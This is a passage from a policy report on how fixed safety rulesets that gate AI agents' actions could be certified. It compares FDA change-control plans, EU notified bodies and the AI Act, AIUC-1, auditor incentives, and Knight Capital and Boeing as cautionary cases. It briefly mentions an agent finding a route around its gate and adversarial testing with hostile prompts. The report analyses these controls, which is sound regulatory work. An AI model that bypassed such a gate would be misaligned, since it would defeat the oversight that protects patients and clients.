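| Default values and clinical definitions | The default fasting glucose target; the number of readings in an average; the highest insulin dose a clinician can set; the definitions of symptoms, such as those of low blood sugar |
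| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dosing ranges that follow clinical guidelines |
| Dosing features | Calculations based on meals; sliding scales, which set a dose according to the current glucose reading |
| Screens and languages | Spanish or Mandarin instructions; a new layout for clinicians; new colours and icons |
| Ways of entering data | Readings from Apple HealthKit or a new glucose monitor; other ways to report doses taken |

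Some of these items are in effect safety rules. The highest dose a clinician can set is a limit like the clinic's R2, and the symptom definitions work much like R5. The plan also covers insulins that did not exist when FDA cleared it, which shows that a maker can plan for a type of change without knowing the details. Other items seem unnecessary, since a new colour scheme that does not change the functions would rarely need an application anyway.

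The dosing features are harder to reconcile with the plan's limits. FDA requires every change to leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged, and the company describes the features as an expansion of options "within the cleared dosing logic". Yet a calculation that counts the carbohydrates in a meal looks like new logic. D-Nav already offered such a calculation, which may be why FDA accepted the feature.

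Before release, a changed version must pass all its automated tests. The doses must still come from fixed rules, and the system must stay as accurate and as fast as before. Readings imported from another device must match manually entered ones exactly, with no errors in unit conversion. Conversion matters because the number for a given glucose level is about 18 times as high in American units as in those used in many other countries (100 versus about 5.6).

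These criteria are strict, but they mostly concern verification. Suppose the company raised the highest dose a clinician can set from 100 units to 200. The tests would confirm that the app now accepts 200 and refuses 201. Clinical experts would have to validate 200 units as a safe limit, and the public documents give no pass mark for their review.

They also omit how far the maximum dose may rise, which symptoms the company may redefine, how many tests make up the 100%, and whether the experts are independent. Neither document describes how the company will monitor a change after release or when it would restore the previous version. A hospital therefore could not learn from the summaries what will limit its patients' insulin next year. The confidential plan may cover these details. FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements,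 but companies can withhold trade secrets.

It also could not learn what kind of agent its patients would be talking to. The company describes the agent as a language model, but neither public document uses that term or mentions machine learning. None of the published categories covers replacing the model. FDA developed these plans largely so that makers could retrain AI models. UpDoc appears to have used one to get advance permission to change the rules, while a new model would need a separate assessment of whether it requires an application.

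The UpDoc case is therefore good evidence that FDA will clear a plan for fixed safety rules around an agent. It does not show whether another company could supply the rules, because UpDoc supplies both the agent and the rules and holds the authorisation.

### Six changes to the clinic's ruleset

Suppose FDA had cleared the clinic's agent and its five rules as one device. The plan would let the maker add drugs to R3 when their official labels warn against taking them with a drug on the clinic's list, exempt drugs from R4 if they do not affect potassium, and move the age limit for potassium tests within stated bounds. Six possible changes would probably sort as follows.

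| Change | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct R2, which blocks lisinopril at exactly 40 mg because of a coding error | Quality-system change | Restores the specification FDA cleared |
| Add the ruleset's version number to the clinicians' screen | Quality-system change | Alters no decision |
| Add a drug to R3 after its label gains a warning about lisinopril | PCCP change | The plan names the source of the warning and the tests |
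| Exempt amlodipine from R4 | PCCP change | The plan allows it if the test cases pass |
| Escalate renewals for pregnant patients | New application | The plan has no such rule, and the gate would need a new type of data |
| Renew drugs for diabetes | New application | Goes beyond the intended use, so no plan could include it |

A quality-system change needs no permission, but the maker still has to test and document it. The size of an edit is a poor guide to which route it should take, because exempting amlodipine may take one line of code but remove a safeguard for thousands of patients. The route also depends on what the maker planned for at the start. If the plan had included the pregnancy rule, with its data source and tests, the maker could have added the rule without a new application.

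A stricter rule can injure people too, so FDA could miss harmful changes if it reviewed only those that loosen a rule. The table shows what might happen to 10,000 renewals of lisinopril if the maker changed R4's maximum age for a potassium test. The figures are invented and assume that 5% of escalated patients run out of tablets before a clinician reaches them.

| Oldest test accepted | Renewals escalated | Patients who run out | Dangerous renewals allowed |
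|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 50 | 8 |
| 18 months | 400 | 20 | 14 |

Tightening the limit from 12 months to 6 would prevent six dangerous renewals but leave another 150 patients without their tablets. Loosening it to 18 months would leave 30 fewer patients without tablets but allow six more dangerous renewals. The better choice depends on how often high potassium and untreated blood pressure cause serious harm, and on whether the clinic can hire more clinicians.

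It can be hard to tell even whether a change strengthens or weakens a safeguard. UpDoc locks when a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, but if the plan covers the symptom, it may adjust the dose instead. If the company added "shaky" to its definition of low blood sugar, the list of symptoms would be longer but the safeguard would be weaker, because a patient who used that word might get a smaller dose instead of a lock.

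Acceptance criteria for a ruleset should therefore limit both missed blocks and false blocks. Similarly, in FDA's intensive care example, false alarms have to fall significantly, and the software's detection rate for emergencies may fall below the original's only by a small margin fixed in advance.

Fixed rules make part of this testing easy. The maker can replay the same 10,000 requests through the old and new versions and list only the decisions that differ. If R4 starts to accept tests up to 18 months old, 600 renewals move from "escalate" to "allow", and clinicians can review every one. Six of the 600 are dangerous in the invented figures, so a careful review would probably find some of them. The replay would not measure how many patients run out of tablets, which depends on how quickly the clinic handles its escalations.

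### Few makers use these plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first dates from the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues call the low rate a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers that nobody has yet identified.

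IMDRF's likely explanations are that a plan takes time and expertise to prepare and can delay a product's launch. It suggests that makers could submit the plan with their first change to the device instead of with the original application. This would suit a ruleset, because the maker would by then know which rules staff complain about. The final guidance also came out in December 2024, about two years into the three-year period that Dabek and colleagues studied, so the rate may rise.

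*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reports what information was publicly available about the 43 plans. The public could find a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Among plans with a notification scheme, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. A new label is a weak way to tell users that a safety limit has changed, because a nurse who has used a product for a year may never look at its instructions again.

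These percentages measure whether an element appears, not whether it is useful. UpDoc's public documents contain a list of changes, a testing protocol and a notification scheme, but a reader cannot find out how high the maximum dose may go.

There is less evidence about how plans work after authorisation. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, one maker describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and could not do meaningfully worse than it in any subgroup. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. These are good criteria for a ruleset too, but doctors can compare Fibresolve's diagnosis with an established one. The right decision about a prescription renewal is often a matter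 of judgement, so the maker of a gate would first have to get clinicians to agree on the answers.

### Whether a plan can cover another company's rules

The main obstacle for a ruleset supplier is that a plan belongs to whoever holds the marketing authorisation for the device. FDA treats an authorised plan as one of the device's technical characteristics and approves it only as part of a particular product. A supplier that sells its rules to 20 device makers would need up to 20 plans before it could add one drug to R3 in all their products. At the rate Dabek and colleagues found, about one of the 20 products would have any plan.

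The supplier could reduce the work by writing a standard plan for all its customers. It would draft the list of changes, the test cases and the assessment of each rule once, and each maker would add tests of its own agent and data. FDA's guidance leaves room for this, since a maker can justify a test method by citing other applications that used it for similar changes. This split makes sense because every product uses the same text of R3 with different medicine lists. Each maker would still need its own authorisation and would have to run its own part of the tests for every update.

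More ambitiously, the supplier could seek authorisation for the ruleset and gate as a device in their own right. In another hypothetical example from FDA's guidance, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions is authorised for one camera, and its plan lets the maker add phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. A ruleset's plan could similarly let the supplier add any agent that sends every prescription through the gate and supplies a medicine list the patient has confirmed that day.

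The comparison is limited because a camera's resolution is easy to measure, while an agent can fail in ways that are harder to measure, such as omitting a symptom, misunderstanding a patient or finding a route around the gate. FDA also currently favours judging the final product that people use. No ruleset supplier appears to have tested this approach, and UpDoc does not show that it would succeed.

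The other serious objection is that a plan covers only the changes its authors foresaw, and surprises often prompt the most urgent changes to a ruleset. Researchers may discover a new danger, or a state may pass a law restricting what an agent can do without a clinician.

Part of the reply is that a maker can foresee the form of a change without foreseeing its content. UpDoc's plan already covers new insulins, even though nobody can know which ones FDA will approve in 2028. A plan for R3 can likewise cover interactions that nobody has discovered yet, because each new one changes the same list and goes through the same tests. But it cannot cover a new type of rule. For example, if researchers found that lisinopril was dangerous for people with a particular gene, the gate would need genetic data, and the maker would have to show that the data were reliable.

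A maker might try to cover such cases with a general clause that allows any new rule that only blocks or escalates. FDA would probably reject the clause as too vague to test. It could also be unsafe, as the invented potassium figures show, although a cap on additional escalations would reduce the danger.

New laws are sometimes easier to accommodate. If the cleared device already has a setting for the patient's minimum age, a clinic can change the setting when a law raises that age. UpDoc's clinicians similarly choose a maximum dose for each patient without involving FDA. But the supplier has to build the setting in advance and test the whole range of values it allows.

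If there is no suitable setting or planned change, the maker can submit a Special 510(k), provided well-established methods exist for testing the new rule. Meanwhile, the clinic can stop using the agent for the affected patients and send their requests to clinicians without FDA's permission. But if the danger concerned lisinopril in general, even safe renewals of the drug would have to wait for a clinician until FDA cleared the new rule.

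## Certification by private bodies under public supervision

A state can approve private companies to certify products instead of assessing every product itself. It checks their work from time to time and withdraws approval from those that do it badly. The state or an accreditor examines each certifier's staff, methods and independence, and the product's maker pays the certifier to examine the product. This lets the state use specialists it could not easily hire. But the maker usually also chooses the certifier, so a strict certifier may lose work to a lenient one.

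### How notified bodies assess medical software

In the EU, private notified bodies do much of the work on medical devices that the FDA does in the United States. A national authority designates each body for particular types of device and monitors it afterwards. Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the authority's first assessment of the body. A manufacturer may choose any notified body designated for its type of device.

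The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. The EU puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa, or in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most medical AI is in class IIa or above, as King & Spalding notes, so a notified body must audit the maker's quality management system, review the technical documentation and carry out inspections. The clinic's agent could well be in class III, because a wrong renewal can be fatal.

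In class III, the notified body reviews the documentation of every device. In class IIa and most of class IIb it reviews a sample, so a company with several similar agents could sell one whose rules no assessor had read. A certificate lasts at most five years. The notified body audits the maker every year and must also visit unannounced at least once every five years. The EU turned to unannounced visits after the French company PIP hid its use of industrial silicone in breast implants from auditors who had announced their visits in advance.

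Notified bodies have not worked consistently. According to the preamble of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), their prices and timetables differ widely, often without a clear reason. When a certificate is due for renewal, some bodies check a few documents and others do almost as much work as for the first certification. The regulation now sets maximum times.

| Step | New certificate | Approval of a change |
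|---|---|---|
| Review of the application or proposed change | 30 days | 30 days |
| Assessment | 120 days for the quality system and, in parallel, 90 for the product | 90 days, if needed |
| Issue of the certificate | 20 days | 20 days, if needed |
| Longest total | 170 days | 140 days |

The review clock can stop up to five times for a change while the maker answers questions. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the limits do not apply to contracts signed before February 25, 2027, and that notified bodies have raised concerns about whether they have the resources to meet them. Adding the pregnancy rule to the clinic's ruleset could therefore take up to 140 days, compared with FDA's target of 90 days for a new 510(k).

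Notified bodies will also have to publish how long their assessments take and how their charges compare with their quotations. This will help device makers find the quickest and cheapest one. Hospitals would probably care more about how many certified devices later injured someone, but the reports do not have to include that.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A notified body must assess some of these systems, but the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, may assess others itself.

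| What the agent does | Assessment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Renews prescriptions, as a device in class IIa or above | Notified body, as part of the device assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Decides whether a person is creditworthy | The provider's own | December 2, 2027 |
| Identifies people remotely by their faces | Notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards | December 2, 2027 |
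| Places trades or pays invoices | None, because these uses are not on the high-risk list | – |

The European Union's original AI Act (2024) prescribes self-assessment for every area on its list of high-risk uses except biometrics. A bank's lending agent therefore needs no outside assessor, even if it decides thousands of mortgage applications. The Act largely follows older product law here, under which notified bodies already assessed medical devices but not loans.

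The rules were to apply from August 2026, or a year later for products such as medical devices, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table. The regulation gives businesses more time without materially reducing the work, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

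A system already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches an agent in July 2028 would therefore have a reason to put off redesigning its gate, even if the new design were safer. Medical device law would still apply to the agent in the meantime.

For a medical device, one notified body will check compliance with both laws. That body must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The 2026 regulation's preamble describes the body's interim power to assess AI as lasting 18 months, which would run out about half a year before the medical rules begin in August 2028. Whether there are enough assessors by then may therefore depend on how quickly national authorities handle the applications. Applicants must also specify which technologies they can assess, using a list with separate codes for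 expert systems, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agentic AI. The clinic's product has fixed rules around a language model that acts as an agent, so its assessor might need all three codes.

The Act provides no certificate for a ruleset sold as a component, but it requires the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. A supplier could not simply refuse to explain R4 to the maker of the clinic's agent. Free open-source components are mostly exempt from this requirement. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaches by "providers and operators", which may not include a company that supplies only rules.

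### Changes planned before the first assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. The 2026 regulation rewrote Article 43(3) but did not change Article 43(4).

The clinic's rules R1 to R4 do not learn, so the exemption as worded does not cover them. Under the Act's definitions, however, a modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it also affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A planned change to a fixed rule therefore seems to need no new assessment either. Bird & Bird describes the exemption as covering high-risk medical AI generally, without mentioning learning.

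Medical device law could still have required approval for the same change. RAPS reports that EU guidance mostly avoids this by advising that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device, but the guidance is not binding.

The result resembles a PCCP with a private company in FDA's place. The maker of the clinic's agent could describe how it will add drugs to R3, the notified body would assess the description, and later additions would need no new certificate. As in the United States, the plan would cover only that maker's product. Article 43(4) does not require the provider to publish the plan. It also does not define how specific the plan must be, and notified bodies will probably disagree about this, since they have disagreed about something as routine as renewing a certificate.

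The law may change again before August 2028. In the negotiations over the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. A separate Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Parliament's health committee has kept most of that proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

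MedTech Europe (2026) also wants to replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic risk-based reviews, and to define more clearly which changes a manufacturer may make on its own. The second request matters more for a ruleset, since five years is far too long to wait for a check on rules that change every month.

### Laboratories that test and list products

American workplaces rely on a similar system for electrical equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified equipment in many categories but does not test it. Instead, it recognises private laboratories to test and certify products under particular standards, and it audits them. A laboratory must be independent of the companies whose products it tests, although they pay its fees. The best known is UL, which insurers backed when it began in 1894.

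For instance, a manufacturer sends samples of a new power supply to UL for testing. If they pass, UL lists the product in a public directory and lets the manufacturer apply the UL mark. Inspectors then visit the factory without warning, typically four times a year, and compare its current output with the samples the laboratory tested. If the manufacturer has switched to a cheaper part without permission, UL can stop it from using the mark.

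A certifier that copied UL's follow-up visits would have to inspect rulesets at the hospitals and banks that use them, rather than at the supplier's premises. Every copy of version 1.0 is identical when delivered, which a hash can confirm, but a hospital can then switch rules off or change a threshold. This is one reason hospitals with the same drug database did so differently on the Leapfrog test.

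UL's treatment of components is more useful to a ruleset supplier. UL can recognise a part that other companies will build into their products, and states the conditions under which the part is acceptable, such as a maximum temperature. Whoever tests the finished product checks those conditions without having to repeat all the tests of the part. A certifier could recognise the clinic's ruleset on similar terms, for use only where every prescription passes through the gate and the patient has confirmed the medicine list that day. Each customer's assessor would then test the connection between agent and gate, and could rely on the certifier for the text of the rules.

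No medical regulator discussed so far offers this, and FDA's proposed master file would not amount to approval of a component. The comparison with electrical parts is also limited, because a thermometer can show whether a part is too hot, but showing that an agent cannot bypass its gate takes an expert search that can miss something.

### AIUC-1, a private standard for agents

AIUC, an American start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, modelled itself partly on UL and launched publicly in July 2025. Its founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers like those that crash-test cars.

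The company's standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service. According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation under the scheme, before an agent can get a certificate, an auditor examines its production code, settings and logs, and testers send it thousands of hostile prompts. The audit takes place every year and the technical tests at least every three months. AIUC updates the standard quarterly.

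The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, considers it a strong fit for healthcare and finance. The clinic would learn less from a certificate than the list of topics suggests. As Joshi and colleagues note, the standard lets each firm decide how to stop unauthorised actions. An auditor could therefore confirm that the agent has a gate and that the gate resists attack without checking whether R4 omits the test that a patient needs after a change of dose. The testing schedule is also slow for a ruleset, since a supplier that updates its rules weekly could release about 13 versions between two rounds of tests.

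Certification can make a company eligible for insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy covering its agents' actions after a certification that involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AI News. If the attacks were independent and none had succeeded, the 3/n rule would put their success rate at no more than 0.06%. But many of the attacks were probably variations on the same few methods, and they wouldn't measure how often an agent makes a mistake with an honest customer.

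Insurance creates a financial incentive to certify accurately, because bad certificates lead to claims. A certifier that only collects fees lacks this incentive. Its strength depends on who pays the claims, since a company that sells policies for other insurers can profit from each sale without bearing the loss. Insurers also care mainly about harm that leads to a claim, and a patient who goes a week without blood pressure tablets because of a false block will probably never make one.

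AIUC combines several roles that UL and OSHA keep apart. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that those certificates make possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. No public authority supervises the scheme the way OSHA supervises a laboratory. BSI, one of the participating certifiers, combines hostile testing with an audit in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI also runs a notified body for medical devices, and an EU state supervises the certificates it issues for devices but not those it issues for agents.

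### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

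A state could, for instance, require that agents approve no more than one dangerous renewal in 10,000 and leave no more than 50 patients in 10,000 without tablets. It would not have to set detailed rules itself, such as how old a potassium test may be. One licensed regulator might rely on test cases and another on inspecting clinics, and the state would learn which method worked better.

All this depends on the state being able to measure outcomes. If the state could not see the missed blocks, a private regulator could win customers by testing for them less carefully, without risking its licence. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might compete by being lax, and rely on government oversight to prevent it.

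SB 813, a California bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a voluntary version. The attorney general could have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and developers who obtained certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, calls such certifiers independent verification organisations. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. It did pass SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. Utah's plan to send new proposals to evaluators approved by its AI office is closer to what Hadfield and Clark describe, except that the state keeps the final decision.

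### Does the client's money make certifiers lenient?

The usual defence of certifiers paid by their clients is that they depend on their reputation. An audit firm with hundreds of clients should not risk its reputation to please one of them. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) reviews how scholars of financial markets have assessed this argument. Most accept that reputation matters, but it protects the public only if outsiders can tell when a certifier has failed and no single client is valuable enough to justify the risk. Some scholars cite the credit rating agencies, whose failures came to light in the 2008 financial crisis, as proof that reputation was not enough.

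Rulesets do not meet the first condition well, because it is hard to notice when one fails to block an action it should have blocked. They may also fail to meet the second while the market is small, because a certifier with four customers can hardly afford to lose one.

Competition among certifiers can make matters worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private test stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if drivers shop for lenient stations. It counts against letting AI companies choose freely among licensed regulators.

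The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more heavily polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. The factory picks and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the board for two years to test a different system on 473 factories.

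About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, with readings that tended to fall just below the limit. The researchers' own measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the false readings were not due to a lack of skill in measuring smoke.

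The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This drop was modest compared with the change in the reports, but it matters a great deal because it means that honest reporting changed what factories did as well as what the board knew about them.

The experiment covered one heavily industrial state and changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. It also does not prove that notified bodies or AIUC's auditors misreport, since these auditors may face stricter supervision or have more to lose. But it is strong evidence that an audit can be close to worthless when the client hires and pays the auditor, and that the same auditors can do much better under different arrangements.

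### What a ruleset scheme could copy

| In Gujarat | For rulesets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of the auditor | An accreditor draws a certifier from those competent in the field | Few firms may understand both agents and prescribing |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Suppliers pay into the fund, with larger fees for larger rulesets | Somebody must set the fee high enough to pay for careful work |
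| Repeat measurements | A second certifier tests some of the same rulesets again | Clinicians may disagree about the right answer |
| Extra pay for accuracy | A bonus when the second set of results matches | Certifiers might learn to agree with each other and not to be right |

Repeat measurements would be the easiest to introduce, and they would work better for fixed rules than they did in Gujarat. Smoke varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading may differ from the engineer's. R2 stays the same, so if a certifier reports that it blocks 41 mg of lisinopril and a second test shows that it does not, the only innocent explanation is a mistake. An accreditor could recheck only one certificate in five, chosen at random, and a certifier that issued ten false ones would still have an 89% chance of being caught at least once.

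The accreditor could also send certifiers a ruleset with deliberate errors, such as an incorrect maximum dose of 400 mg, without telling them which ruleset it was. Because the errors are deliberate, the accreditor knows what the certifiers should find. The method could also partly test validation if clinicians wrote a ruleset that omitted a danger they all agreed on.

To make certification more open, Langenbucher suggests that certifiers publish their test methods and standards in general terms, along with a short certificate or score for each product. She would also require certifiers to be accredited and independent, on the model of notified bodies, and clients to have something like an audit committee, with members who can explain technical findings to lawyers and managers. A hospital's committee would also need a clinician, because a report that the gate passed 98% of its tests means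 little until somebody asks which tests it failed.

Random assignment and central payment need legal backing. The factories in Gujarat had to be audited, so they could not avoid a strict auditor. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a company assigned a strict certifier could drop out or choose another scheme. Only a law, or customers and insurers who all insisted on the same certificate, could prevent that.

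EU law already contains part of the reform. For certain high-risk systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the 2026 regulation makes the Office responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, and the regulation does not require the Commission to choose the body at random. The arrangement excludes medical devices, so the maker of the clinic's agent would still choose its own assessor.

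## Firms that certify their own rules

A regulator can also let a firm approve its own products or rules, under inspection. The firm knows its systems better than any outside assessor and can change them the same day, but it profits from approving them. American regulators use this approach in stock trading and aviation, and the FDA tested a version for medical software.

| Scheme | What someone certifies | Who signs | How changes are handled |
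|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule, for stockbrokers | The broker's automated checks on orders | The broker's chief executive, every year | The broker makes them and records the reasons |
| Delegated approval, for aircraft | That parts of a design meet federal safety standards | Employees of the manufacturer, acting for the regulator | The same employees can approve many of them |
| Pre-Cert, for medical software | The firm's quality and safety culture | FDA, after an appraisal | A shorter review, or none for some low-risk software |

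### Automated checks on every stock order

The closest match to a safety ruleset is Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, including brokers that let customers send orders through their connections.

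The rule in effect requires a gate, because the broker's software must reject certain orders before they reach the exchange. These are orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have a price or size that looks wrong, seem to duplicate another order, or involve a stock the customer may not trade. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the staff's views and is not binding, explains that the checks cover orders from computers as well as from people. The gate therefore already applies to an AI agent that trades through a broker. A broker does not comply by sending a bad order and cancelling it at once, because the exchange might execute it first.

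These checks mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could still lose a client's savings through a series of foolish trades that stay within every limit.

A broker may buy the checks from a software company or an exchange, but must keep "direct and exclusive control" of them, and only the broker may adjust them during the day. The one exception is that a broker may sign a contract giving another broker control of some legal checks, but not the financial ones, if the second broker is closer to the final customer and can apply them better. The first broker remains responsible for whether those checks work.

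The company that supplies the checks on a customer's orders must be independent of that customer. SEC staff consider business ties as well as ownership. By the same standard, a ruleset supplier that earned most of its income from an agent's developer could not supply the gate for that agent. The broker must also do its own investigation of the product rather than simply rely on the supplier's word, even if the supplier is a regulated exchange.

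A firm that certifies its own rules can change them without outside approval. If a customer reaches a $5 million limit at 11:00, the broker can raise it at 11:05, provided it follows its own procedures and documents the reason. The maker of a medical device might wait three months to loosen a comparable rule. But a broker that earns a commission on each trade has a reason to raise a limit that stops trades.

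The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the checks and procedures comply with the rule. According to *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, that certificate is based on periodic tests of the checks.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. On August 1, the firm's software malfunctioned and cost it more than $460 million (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

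Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

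When the market opened, orders with the switch turned on started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function, so the server kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, with an eventual loss of about $10 million per minute.

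Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had automated checks, but most of them came before the router. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The clinic could have the same problem if its gate approved Ruth's renewal once and faulty software behind the gate sent it to the pharmacy 50 times. A certificate for a ruleset should therefore state where the gate is and what software can alter an action after the gate checks it.

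One account, which collected trades that Knight could not match to an order, had a limit of $2 million. Exceeding the limit did not stop any orders, so somebody had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had missed all this in its compliance reviews. Staff mostly verified the existing checks, listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so nobody had validated the checks as a set. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

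The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its checks complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the checks complied. Eight senior employees, who also believed this, had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Even with the correct wording, the certificate would have been false, because the checks did not comply.

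Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and hired an independent consultant to review its controls, according to the SEC. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had lost. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that this was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight therefore had a strong financial reason to get its checks right, and still failed. A hospital has a weaker financial reason, since patients bear much of the harm when a gate lets through a dangerous prescription. But Knight's failure is a single case from the rule's early days, and we can't infer from it how many mistaken orders the same kind of check has stopped at other brokers.

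### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees to approve parts of aircraft designs because it has too few engineers to examine everything. Under the current system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who check designs on the agency's behalf but are still paid by the company. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. It still issues the final aircraft certificate.

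Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved new flight software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. It reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

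Boeing's representatives knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might need more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not tell the FAA.

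Not all of this broke FAA rules. Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result, for example, so the process could not protect passengers from the danger it showed. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS.

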